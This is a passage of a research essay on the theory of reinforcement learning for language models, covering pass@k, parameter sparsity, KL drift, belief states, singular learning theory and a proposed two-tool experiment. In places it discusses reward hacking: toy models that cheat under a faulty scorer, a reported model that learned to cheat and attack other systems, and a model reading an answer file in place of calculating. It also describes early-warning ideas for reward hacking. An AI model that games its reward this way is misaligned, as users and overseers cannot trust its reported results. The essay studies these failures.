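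The researchers also found that RL mainly reweighted strategies the reference model already used. This finding is compatible with a gain at large *k*, as the case of the one-in-a-million solution shows.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Across four tests, including multi-turn programming, database queries and a small grid game, the RL-trained models stayed ahead of their reference models as the number of attempts grew. The advantage shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns per attempt, and on some tasks it reversed.

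To find out why, the researchers put both models in the same intermediate situations and compared their next actions. The RL-trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid-game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting after an inserted mistake, the RL-trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the reference model.

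Repairing errors can greatly improve a model's success rate, even if it makes errors just as often. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has a 30% chance of making an error at each step, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs 10% of its errors, it completes the task 4% of the time. If it repairs 80%, it completes the task 54% of the time. Repairs take extra turns, which would explain why the advantage disappears when turns are tightly limited.

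Zhu and colleagues also found that the reference model assigned the RL-trained model's individual actions almost as much probability as its own, but that whole successful trajectories were far more probable under the RL-trained policy. They suggest that RL helps the model join plausible actions into reliable sequences. The comparison of whole trajectories is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the probability of their exact text, and any particular long text is improbable even for a model that often succeeds in some other way.

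*KARL* (2026) reports a large gain for agents that search for information. After three rounds of RL, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the reference model's best of sixteen. The paper treats this as evidence of new ability, but the gain could also come from better selection, since the reference model might have matched that score with several hundred attempts.

On present evidence, in single-response tasks that pretraining covers well, RL mostly selects among responses the model could already produce. In tasks with many turns, it can also enable the model to complete tasks that the reference model would rarely complete, using steps the reference model could already take. The case for keeping theory focused on pretraining therefore weakens as developers train on longer tasks, because the steps a model can take do not determine which long sequences it can sustain.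 Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the balance between these two effects could be different in the largest companies' runs.

### What changes inside the network

Comparing parameters before and after training seems a more direct way to measure RL's contribution. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for publicly released models. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the parameters unchanged, within a small tolerance, whereas imitation training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

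The researchers then repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to the originals and did at least as well on average. Runs with different random seeds also tended to change the same parameters, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. These results could mean that RL adjusts a small part of the network and leaves the rest as it was after pretraining.

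Much of this pattern comes from rounding. These models store their parameters in bfloat16, a compact number format precise to only two or three digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the format loses any update smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's size. Adding 0.003 to a parameter equal to 1, for example, leaves it at 1. Developers use small learning rates in RL to keep training stable, so many updates fall below this threshold. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained with a more precise format, the models performed just as well and no parameters stayed unchanged.

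A more careful count still shows a difference between RL and imitation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for the number format and found that RL left 36% to 92% of stored parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for imitation. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share falls as RL continues. RL therefore seems to make many small changes rather than a few large ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found these changes in nearly every layer, spread over almost all the available directions within each weight matrix.

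None of these counts shows whether RL has built new circuits. Many parameters can change without affecting what the network computes, as in the earlier example of rescaling the weights around a unit. But a small change might connect two circuits that had worked separately. Small updates fit Olah's suggestion that later training reuses existing circuits, but they don't confirm it.

They are more clearly useful to theorists who want to extend SLT. If RL stays near the pretrained solution, the LLC and susceptibilities measured at that solution might help predict what RL will do. This still needs to be tested, because a small change in the parameters can still change the network's output a great deal.

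### How far the policy moves

Shenfeld and colleagues were mainly interested in forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used no KL penalty in RL. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by RL kept more of their old abilities than those trained by imitation.

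The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image experiment, where measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. How far the policy moved depended on whether the model trained on its own output. RL that learned only from correct responses moved the policy about as little as RL that also learned from failures.

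The paper includes a theorem that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The argument treats training as repeatedly keeping only the correct responses and fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps need not behave this way. In the earlier toy example of honest solutions and cheats, policy gradient without a penalty left less than a twentieth as much cheating as the policy in the theorem would.

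The experiments also suggest that RL doesn't find exactly the closest policy. In the image task, the researchers calculated the closest set of correct answers and trained a model to imitate it. This model forgot less than the one trained by RL. So RL tends to keep a policy fairly near its starting point even without a penalty, which makes a theory of that starting point more useful. But several policies may be about equally near, and distance alone doesn't determine which one the model reaches.

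### What the model tends to do

A change can be small by all of these measures and still transform a model's usual behaviour. Suppose a reference model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a programming task. It then has a 92% chance of cheating at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the cheating rate to 90%, that chance rises to practically 100%. Measured over 256 attempts, RL has barely changed what the model can do, but a user is now 90 times as likely to see it cheat in any one attempt.

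Average KL divergence can also stay small despite a change like this. If cheating rises from 1% to 50% but only on 2% of prompts, the average divergence from the reference model is about 0.03, less than a tenth of that in the earlier example where a reward raised one of two responses from 10% to 45%. A large change in behaviour doesn't need many parameters either, as the experiment that trained only 13 numbers showed.

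When Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on multi-turn programming, its reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331, but the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.097. Lower-quality steps may be harmless in a programming exercise, but they matter when a mistake can't be undone, as with a payment or a deleted database. Varying the number of turns allowed during training reduced the decline in step quality, so it depended on the RL setup.

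In a more serious case, Anthropic trained a model in 80 faulty environments, and it became more likely to cheat and attack other systems. The company measured the model's behavior but didn't test whether the reference model could produce the same actions in 256 attempts, which it may well have been able to do. For someone worried about what a deployed model will do, the problem is that these actions became more frequent, whether or not RL created the ability.

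The results on ability therefore don't settle which training stage theorists should study. Pretraining is a good place to start for those who want to know the limits of what a model can do, at least for single-response tasks. Theorists who want to know which of its possible behaviours people will see also need to study RL, but they can't ignore pretraining, because RL can reinforce a cheat only if the model produces it during training.

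## Whether computational mechanics carries over to reinforcement learning

Simplex could calculate what its networks should store because a good predictor has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. An agent trained on reward has to distinguish them only if the difference affects how it should act. It can often act well with much less information, and then the theory no longer determines what the network should store.

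### What a reward leaves out

Suppose a system is in one of two hidden states, A or B, and an agent must say which. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before answering, it can check the state, which reduces its reward by 0.2. If the agent believes A has probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* for answering A and 1 − *p* for answering B. Checking first gives 0.8 whatever *p* is. The agent should therefore check first when *p* is 0.6 and answer A immediately when *p* is 0.9.

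The best action is to name B when the belief is below 0.2, pay when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and name A when it is above 0.8. An agent that stored only the range its belief fell into would earn as much as one that stored the exact number. Without the option to pay, the only threshold is at 0.5. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 then lead to the same action, so reward alone gives the agent no reason to store the difference. A predictor would need to store it if A and B gave different probabilities for later observations.

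The difference matters again if more evidence can arrive before the agent answers. An observation that is three times as likely in B as in A lowers a belief in A from 0.6 to 0.33, or from 0.9 to 0.75, so the agent should name B in the first case and A in the second.

Varying the task has a similar effect. Suppose the price of learning the state varies, and the agent finds out the price only after seeing the evidence. At a belief of 0.6 it should pay up to 0.4, and at 0.9 up to 0.1. An agent that might face any price has to store its belief precisely.

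Whether a network needs to track the belief also depends on the training method. In Q-learning, a network learns to estimate the expected future reward of each action. Even without the option to pay, its estimate for naming A should be 0.6 in one case and 0.9 in the other, so it has to distinguish the two cases. Policy gradient methods train the probabilities of actions instead. Without a KL penalty, the best policy names A every time in both cases. With a penalty of strength 0.5 and a reference model that picks A and B equally often, the best policy names A 60% of the time at a belief of 0.6 and 83% of the time at 0.9, so the network again has a reason to track the belief.

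Any theory of what agents store would also need a different account of compression. Shai told AXRP that Sarah Marzen, one of his co-authors, had worked out how merging belief states affects predictive accuracy. Nearby beliefs give similar predictions, so merging them reduces accuracy only a little. In the game with the option to pay, an agent can merge beliefs of 0.81 and 0.99 without losing any reward. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.85 are closer together but require different actions.

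### Belief states in control problems

RL researchers already have a theory of belief states for partially observed problems, in which the agent's observations do not fully reveal the state of its environment. Ehrlich and colleagues trace it back to work by Åström in 1965. The agent updates its belief after each action and observation using the rule

new belief in state s′ ∝ probability of the observation in s′ × sum over s of (probability that the action moves s to s′ × old belief in s)

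An agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in prediction, except that the transition probabilities depend on its action. If the agent assigns probability 0.6 to state A and takes an action that swaps A with the only other state, its probability for A becomes 0.4 before it observes anything new.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses the standard result that the belief is sufficient for acting optimally. The highest expected future reward depends on the history only through the belief, so an agent that keeps only its belief can still achieve that reward. But an optimal agent does not always need the full belief, as the naming game shows. Computational mechanics is more useful for predictors because it also identifies the distinctions they need.

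The choice of probe is also less obvious for agents. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) studies transformers trained to predict games of chance, and justifies linear probes by showing that the probabilities of the next observation are a linear function of the belief. In the naming game, the expected reward of each action is also linear in the belief, but the best action changes abruptly at the thresholds. A network that only has to choose actions may therefore be less likely to store its belief in a form that a linear probe can read.

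### Processes with inputs

Computational mechanics includes a theory of systems that respond to inputs. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) studies channels, which turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, possibly with some randomness. For an agent's environment, the inputs would be actions and the outputs observations.

Barnett and Crutchfield place two pasts in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. These causal states and the rules for moving between them make up the channel's epsilon-transducer. They prove that the causal states predict the outputs as well as the whole past does, and that no equally predictive grouping of pasts stores less information.

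One of their example channels outputs a 1 if the current and previous inputs are both 0, and a 0 otherwise. It has two causal states, one for each possible previous input. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the two states are equally likely, and keeping track of the state takes one bit. If every input is a 1, the channel is always in the same state, so keeping track of it takes no bits.

An agent's policy therefore affects how much there is to remember, and this amount can rise or fall during RL even if the environment stays the same. The policy changes how often each causal state occurs but does not change the transducer. This makes the transducer a better starting point for RL than a theory that treats observations as coming from one fixed source.

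Barnett and Crutchfield assume that the channel's rules stay the same over time, which would not hold in an environment where other agents are learning. This may be less of a problem than it seems. Riechers told AXRP that belief updating matters more than the minimal predictor for understanding neural networks, and that it does not require a process whose statistics stay constant.

A more serious limitation is that they keep the theory's basic assumption that "only prediction matters". The transducer preserves every distinction that could affect the observations after some sequence of actions, including actions no sensible agent would take. If the reward counts as one of the outputs, the causal states contain everything that could help the agent choose, so they set an upper limit on what it needs to remember. An agent trained by RL may remember much less.

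Barnett and Crutchfield also proposed representing an agent and its environment as two transducers, each providing the other's inputs, but left the analysis to future work. Ehrlich and colleagues' transformer learned to predict a pair of agents connected in this way, but it was an outside observer whose predictions did not affect what either agent did.

### World models in general agents

The game with varying prices suggests that an agent must know more to succeed at many tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that are given a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. If an agent does well on enough goals that take many steps, its policy must contain a good approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

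The proof infers these probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed with probability *p*, which the researcher doesn't know. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by succeeding in at most *k* of its next 100 attempts or by succeeding in more than *k*. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options. A capable robot bets on more than *k* successes when *k* is small and on at most *k* when *k* is large. If it switches when *k* is about 70, *p* is about 0.7.

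Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. The agent's probability of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If *n* rises to 10,001, it is at most about 0.007.

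The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes traps like the one-way doors in Kosoy's work. The agent must also see the full state and never choose actions at random. Language-model agents usually violate these last two conditions.

Planning is essential to the result. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about only the next state even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy. The requirement to do well on every goal seems less important in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

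*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of their environment. This version requires the agent to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that chose between the two bets by flipping a coin would always achieve at least half, and its choices would reveal nothing.

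This theorem does not require the agent to have belief states, so it is not the result that computational mechanics needs. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best policy chooses the better bet with its first action and then moves at random, ignoring its observations. The agent needs to know the transition probabilities to choose the bet, but it never needs to know which state it is in. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes notes that it fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might fail if the agent had to be quick.

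The world model in both theorems consists of the environment's rules, whereas a belief state is a running estimate of the current situation. Richens and colleagues study fully observed environments, where the agent already knows the current state and doesn't need to estimate it. Their method also works from the agent's choices, so it doesn't reveal the geometry of the network's activations, and they point out that it doesn't show whether the agent uses its world model to plan. The theorems support the idea that broadly capable agents need predictive knowledge, but they can't replace Simplex's detailed predictions about networks trained on text.

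### Belief states in networks trained on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues looked for belief states inside networks trained by Q-learning. They used five kinds of recurrent network, which carry a list of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads and has to turn towards a treasure, but it sees which way to turn only at the start. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief, that is, how many bits of information one gives about the other.

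In a corridor of length 50, reward and mutual information both rose during training. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the full reward. The agent can always work out exactly where it is in this maze, so the task tests memory more than uncertainty. But networks with more information about the belief also tended to earn more when the agent sometimes moved at random, and when it climbed a mountain using only noisy measurements of altitude. Across five versions of the tasks, the linear correlation between reward and mutual information ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

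The researchers then added variables that drifted randomly and had no effect on the reward, which the agent observed with noise. A network trained to predict its observations would have to track these variables. During Q-learning, the network's hidden state gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the irrelevant variables. In the maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. This is good evidence that reward changes what a network stores in the way the theory of control suggests. However, with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, partly because there was much more to know about them.

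These results may not carry over to language models, because Q-learning requires more information than choosing actions does. Storing which way to turn takes one bit, so most of the 6.5 bits must describe the agent's position in the corridor. An agent that can recognise the crossroads doesn't need its position to choose actions, but a network needs it to estimate future reward, because the task discounts rewards by 2% per step. A treasure worth 4 on arrival is worth 3.27 from ten steps away and 1.46 from fifty.

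Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that learning these values generally takes richer information than following the best policy. They leave policy gradient methods to future work but expect similar results, because a policy's value function approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. This is a stronger reason to expect belief states in a network that estimates values than in one that only chooses actions. However, they also cite a 2020 study by Mikulik and others, in which the hidden states of recurrent policies closely matched the information used by the optimal policy. The agents in that study faced a new, randomly drawn environment in each episode.

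Mutual information is also less specific than the geometry Simplex looks for, because it detects information stored in any form, including forms the rest of the network can't easily use. A stronger test would be to edit the stored belief and check whether the agent's actions change as Bayes' rule implies. Ehrlich and colleagues did this with a predictor, checking its outputs instead of actions.

Some newer work builds belief states into agents instead of looking for them. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) modifies a recurrent architecture so that its memory stores the agent's estimate and its uncertainty separately. The networks that choose actions and estimate values both read this memory. The design might produce better agents, but it can't show whether reward alone would lead an ordinary network to form a belief state.

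Simplex's published work has focused on prediction. All the projects it described as complete in July 2025 used networks trained to predict the next token, and none used RL. The 2026 papers by Shai, Ray and their colleagues on mixtures and on separable processes also concern predictors.

### Belief geometry after pretraining

A language model could also acquire belief states in pretraining and keep them through RL. There is a theoretical reason to expect that RL with a KL penalty would often preserve them. The penalised optimum that Korbak and colleagues describe is a probability distribution over whole responses. To sample from it one token at a time, a network has to give the right probability for every next token. Such a network is therefore an ideal predictor of a new source, the reference model's output reweighted by the reward. A theorist could calculate that source's belief states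 before RL began, at least for a small artificial task.

The earlier source emits one symbol, three coin flips and then the first symbol again. If RL gives a model pretrained on this source a reward of 1 for each head, with a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy raises the chance of heads from 50% to 73% but still repeats the first symbol at the end. The model therefore still has to remember that symbol throughout the flips. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes heads earns the full reward whatever symbol comes last, so the model doesn't need to remember the first one.

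This argument does not cover every kind of RL. Developers often use little or no penalty, and experiments by Yue and colleagues suggest that training can end far from the penalised optimum even with a penalty. The argument also applies only to text that the model writes, so belief states that are useful only for predicting the user's prompt or a tool's output could fade during RL.

Evidence about whether they fade is mostly indirect. RL tends to make small changes to a language model's parameters and keep its policy fairly close to the reference model, which suggests that much of the geometry survives. However, Lambrechts and colleagues found that networks lost information irrelevant to the reward. Their networks were small and had not been pretrained, so this result might not apply to a large pretrained model after a short period of RL.

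A recent method could test this more directly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave existing language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. It fitted linear probes at each layer on 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested them on another 4,000. The probes recovered the belief states better than controls that used shuffled or random beliefs. They also recovered more information than next-token probabilities alone would provide, and the surplus was larger for processes where the theory implies it should be.

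Researchers could run the same probes on a model before and after RL. The sequences are part of the prompt, so this would test the belief states that a policy gradient does least to preserve. If the probes worked equally well after RL, that would show the geometry had survived, but not that it was useful for RL, because it could be left over from pretraining.

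## What a first successful result in reinforcement learning would have to show

Researchers could estimate the LLC or run belief-state probes on a model after RL, get sensible numbers, and still have explained nothing about RL, because the numbers might only describe what pretraining left behind. A first successful result should meet stricter requirements, and five seem reasonable:

- It concerns a pretrained language model under RL, not a network trained from scratch.
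- It includes a prediction that the researchers make before the run.
- The prediction beats those from simpler methods.
- It holds in random environments and while the training data changes.
- It supports an intervention that changes what the model learns.

No source sets out this list, but AISI's *Learning Theory*, the agenda for this field in the institute's Alignment Project, supports three parts of it (advance prediction, intervention and changing data). The agenda describes most current explanations of failures in unfamiliar situations as after-the-fact stories, and asks for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. It also asks which few variables distinguish one phase of training from another (the LLC is a candidate), whether developers could monitor them during large runs, and which interventions would then work. In RL the data shifts as the policy improves, and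 AISI knew of no earlier work on whether theories of learning from fixed data can extend to this case.

AISI also wants early warnings of reward hacking. One suggestion is to train two reward models on separate features of the responses, then check whether their gradients suddenly diverge before the hacking starts. Another is to split each policy gradient into a part that serves the real goal and a part that only raises the measured reward.

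The rest of the list is inferred from results so far. RL on a language model starts from a network that can already behave in many ways, so findings about a network that starts with random behaviour may not apply to it. Random environments matter because Elliott and colleagues' theorem, which extends SLT to RL, excludes most of them. The comparison with simpler methods matters because some of them already forecast reward well.

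### Fitted curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on RL experiments. They found that a model's pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 4,000 GPU hours, with *B* = 1. Its pass rate is 45% at that point, 52.5% after 12,000 hours and 57% after 36,000.

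In the study's largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling. A theorist explaining differences in ceilings would therefore need differences larger than that, and would have to rule out mundane causes such as numerical precision. In one comparison, computing the network's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

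This method needs data from the early part of a run to forecast the rest, and Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU hours because including them made the fits less stable. The forecasts cover only new problems of the same kind as those in training, and they work best for stable training recipes.

Later work suggests that a close fit is easy to get. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the early data with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. Further out, the two curves can give substantially different predictions. In the example above, a straight line through the values at 4,000 and 12,000 hours predicts 67.5% at 108,000 hours, whereas the S-shaped curve predicts 58.9%. Researchers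 should therefore test a theory on data well beyond the range used to fit it.

Simple models can also make predictions beyond fitting training curves. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives an equation for average reward that has the same form as the equation for a weight moving on a spring, with friction and random pushes. The equation fitted training curves for three models with an R² of at least 0.91. It also predicts that the number of responses per prompt barely affects the average curve, which was approximately true in the experiments.

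A developer can even get evidence about whether RL will help before the run begins. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, trained web-browsing agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters. None of their 18 runs credibly improved a strong starting model on tasks it had largely mastered. They conclude that GRPO helps only if the starting model succeeds more often when it samples its responses than when it always picks the most probable token. Checking this takes little compute, so a theory that predicted only whether RL would help would have to predict it better than this check does.

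### Reward and entropy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is zero if the model is certain of every token it writes. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues tracked entropy in eleven models from four families, using three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula described the relation well:

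R = b − a × exp(H)

where *H* is the entropy and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each case. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and a starting entropy of 0.35, accuracy starts at 29%. When entropy has fallen by 73%, accuracy is 45%, and it can't go above 50%, because entropy can't fall below zero. These values are invented, but they reproduce the reported pattern, with 76% of the possible gain already made.

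The formula describes runs in which nobody tries to control entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that developers can raise or lower entropy by changing the limits on each policy update. verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for an RL training library, reports that the better of Cui and colleagues' methods for controlling entropy beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model. These methods did better even though keeping entropy higher would lower the reward if *a* and *b* never changed. So the formula is useful for forecasting an ordinary run but is a poor guide to the effects of controlling entropy.

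Entropy can also help predict behaviour other than reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that larger drops in entropy are associated with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. A theorist who predicts a loss of calibration should therefore compare that prediction with one based on entropy.

### Equally rewarded policies

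Suppose one model solves tasks honestly 90% of the time and cheats 10% of the time, while another does the reverse, and a faulty scorer gives full reward for both. The two models have the same expected reward. If honest and cheating responses are equally varied, they also have the same entropy. Neither the scaling curve nor the entropy formula can then distinguish the models, although a user would care a great deal which one they got. Predicting which policy RL will produce is therefore a good target for a foundational theory.

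The simplest competing explanation here is how often the model produced each behaviour before reinforcement learning. In the earlier toy example, a model that began with ten honest solutions for every cheat stayed mostly honest, with or without a KL penalty.

SLT can give a different answer. Elliott and colleagues' extension to RL keeps the free energy formula but replaces the loss with regret, reads the LLC from the shape of the regret, and counts trajectories instead of training examples. If two policies have equal regret, their free energies differ by the difference in their LLCs times log *n*, where *n* is the number of trajectories. The odds in favour of the simpler policy, the one with the lower LLC, are then about *n* to the power of the LLC difference. If the cheating policy's LLC is lower by 2, then after 1,000 trajectories the generalised posterior favours it by about a million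 to one, however rare it was at the start. Real training might not behave like the posterior, but the two answers differ enough for an experiment to decide between them.

### A worked experiment

An experiment with two tools could test this. A small pretrained language model receives arithmetic word problems with numbers too large for it to handle unaided. It may write one command, either a calculation for a calculator or a request to open a file of answers. A program sends the tool's output to the scorer, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model is meant to use the calculator. But it can open the file with the same command every time, while using the calculator requires it to write the right calculation for each problem, so the file route is probably simpler.

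The training is affordable. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one machine with eight A100 chips. Training improved scores on about 80% of their mathematical evaluations but helped less with coding and science questions, which is a reason to start with arithmetic.

Before the main run, the researchers would use a little imitation training to make the model use the calculator correctly 10% of the time and the file 1% of the time. They would then train two extra copies by imitation, one that always writes the correct sum and one that always opens the file, and estimate each copy's LLC using the regret from the planned RL task. They would need these copies to estimate the LLC of a policy that training has not yet reached. If the file copy has the lower LLC, SLT predicts that the file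 route will win when both routes earn the same reward, whereas based on the starting frequencies, they would expect the calculator to win.

To forecast when a change will happen, the researchers could remove the answers to a fixed 5% of problems from the file. Always using the calculator would then have a regret of 0, and always opening the file would have a regret of 0.05. Elliott and colleagues give a formula for the number of trajectories *n* at which the posterior switches from the simpler policy to the better one:

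n / log n = difference in LLC / difference in regret

If the LLCs differ by 50, the right-hand side is 1,000 and *n* is about 9,100. With 64 responses per update, SLT would predict that the model relies on the file first and switches to the calculator after about 142 updates. This prediction counts each training response as one observation for the posterior, as Elliott and colleagues do to relate the two processes, but no theorem justifies it. The formula also assumes that both copies are at local minima of the regret. The researchers would need to check this, because a slight shift from the file towards correct sums might raise the reward.

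Estimating the LLC may take more compute than the RL. For one estimate in their small grid world, Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels (starting layouts of the grid) at each step, or 144 million levels. If a language model had to write 100 tokens for each level, that would be about 14 billion tokens. The two-tool task could take less compute. If each problem has only a few acceptable sums, the researchers can calculate the expected reward without having the model generate any responses. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to those sums and, where the file has the answer, to the file command.

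The researchers should fix the learning rate in advance. Gan and colleagues found that a middle rate made their agent worse and a high rate made it collapse, so the effect of a change in learning rate could be mistaken for a phase transition. A control run with wrong answers in the file would show whether the model opens the file because doing so earns reward. The researchers should also publish their forecasts before running the experiment. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) provides a precedent by pre-registering a comparison between GRPO and fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses.

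### Random tools and changing data

Elliott and colleagues' theorem requires that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. The two-tool task meets this condition if the tools always behave in the same way. If the calculator instead fails at random in 10% of uses and the file in 15%, the best expected reward is 0.9, but a trajectory with no failure earns 1, so the theorem no longer applies. The two routes' expected rewards still differ by 0.05, so the researchers could compare the forecast's accuracy with and without random failures while keeping the difference in regret the same.

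They could change the data as Khatri and colleagues' recipe does, by permanently dropping a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. The mix of problems then depends on what the policy has learned. Elliott and colleagues' version of SLT also corrects for responses from older policies, by weighting each trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, the weight is about 21,000, and a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. For a command of 20 tokens, the weight is only 1.22, which is another reason to begin with short commands.

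Computational mechanics needs a version of the task in which the agent has something to infer. Suppose the calculator is sometimes broken. It succeeds 75% of the time when working and 25% of the time when broken, and between uses it stays in the same condition with probability 0.9. The prompt shows the results of earlier uses. After a long series of successes, the agent should assign a probability of 0.86 to the calculator working. One error lowers this to 0.63, and a second lowers it to 0.39.

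If opening the file now always earns a reward of 0.5, the model should switch to it when its belief falls below 0.5. After a long series of successes, it should switch at the second error, but if it starts with a belief of 0.5, it should switch at the first. A theorist could calculate these beliefs before the run, use probes to look for them afterwards, and then change a stored belief from 0.39 to 0.63 to see whether the model returns to the calculator. This would test what the policy stores and uses, but computational mechanics alone would not predict which of two equally rewarded policies training selects.

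### What would count as failure

SLT would fail if it predicted that most runs would settle on the file and most settled on the calculator instead. It would also fail if the LLC estimates for the two routes overlapped so much that they could support either forecast. If the starting frequencies favoured the same route as the LLCs, a correct forecast would be weak evidence for SLT, and the researchers would have to adjust those frequencies until they favoured the other route.

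Timing needs a demanding comparison too. In Elliott and colleagues' grid world, a simulated mouse learns to find cheese that is often in one corner. They fitted the time at which the mouse began to steer towards the corner by routes that pass through the cheese where possible, using a formula with only two training settings:

steps = −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1h

Here α is the share of episodes that place the cheese at random, and *h* measures how far ahead the agent values rewards. For α = 0.6 and *h* = 50, the formula gives about 988 steps. It had an R² of 0.993 and an error of at most 9.1% without using the LLC. Its coefficients came from the same runs that it describes, so it isn't an advance forecast. Even so, an SLT forecast with a typical error of 30% would be less useful than this regression to anyone who could do a few trial runs, though it would be valuable if it worked without any.

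Computational mechanics could fail here because probes cannot find the calculated beliefs in a model that chooses tools well, or because editing those beliefs does not change its choices. A simpler rule, such as counting the last few errors, might also predict the choices as well as the calculated beliefs do, in which case researchers would have no evidence that the model tracks anything more detailed.

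An intervention needs a control. SLT researchers might use susceptibilities to pick a small set of problems whose removal should delay the file route. Removing an equal number of similar problems should then have less effect. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind in the grid world. Removing starting positions chosen using susceptibilities cut the share of runs that reached the best policy from 91% to 67%, while removing mirror-image positions instead left it at 89%.

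They used about 100 runs for each condition. With only ten runs per condition, if nine reached the best policy in one and seven in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 58% of the time. A theorist limited to ten runs per condition needs to predict a much larger effect.

### How existing results score

| Requirement | SLT | Computational mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language model under RL | Not met: agents trained from scratch in a grid world | Not met: language models without RL, or small RL networks trained from scratch |
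| Prediction before the run | Partly met: predicts that the LLC rises when regret falls | Met for predictors, but only in general terms for RL |
| Better than simpler methods | Not shown for the timing of changes | Met for some predictors, untested in RL |
| Random environments and changing data | Partly met: covers data from older policies, excludes most random environments | Partly met: covers random environments, but its theory of processes with inputs assumes fixed rules |
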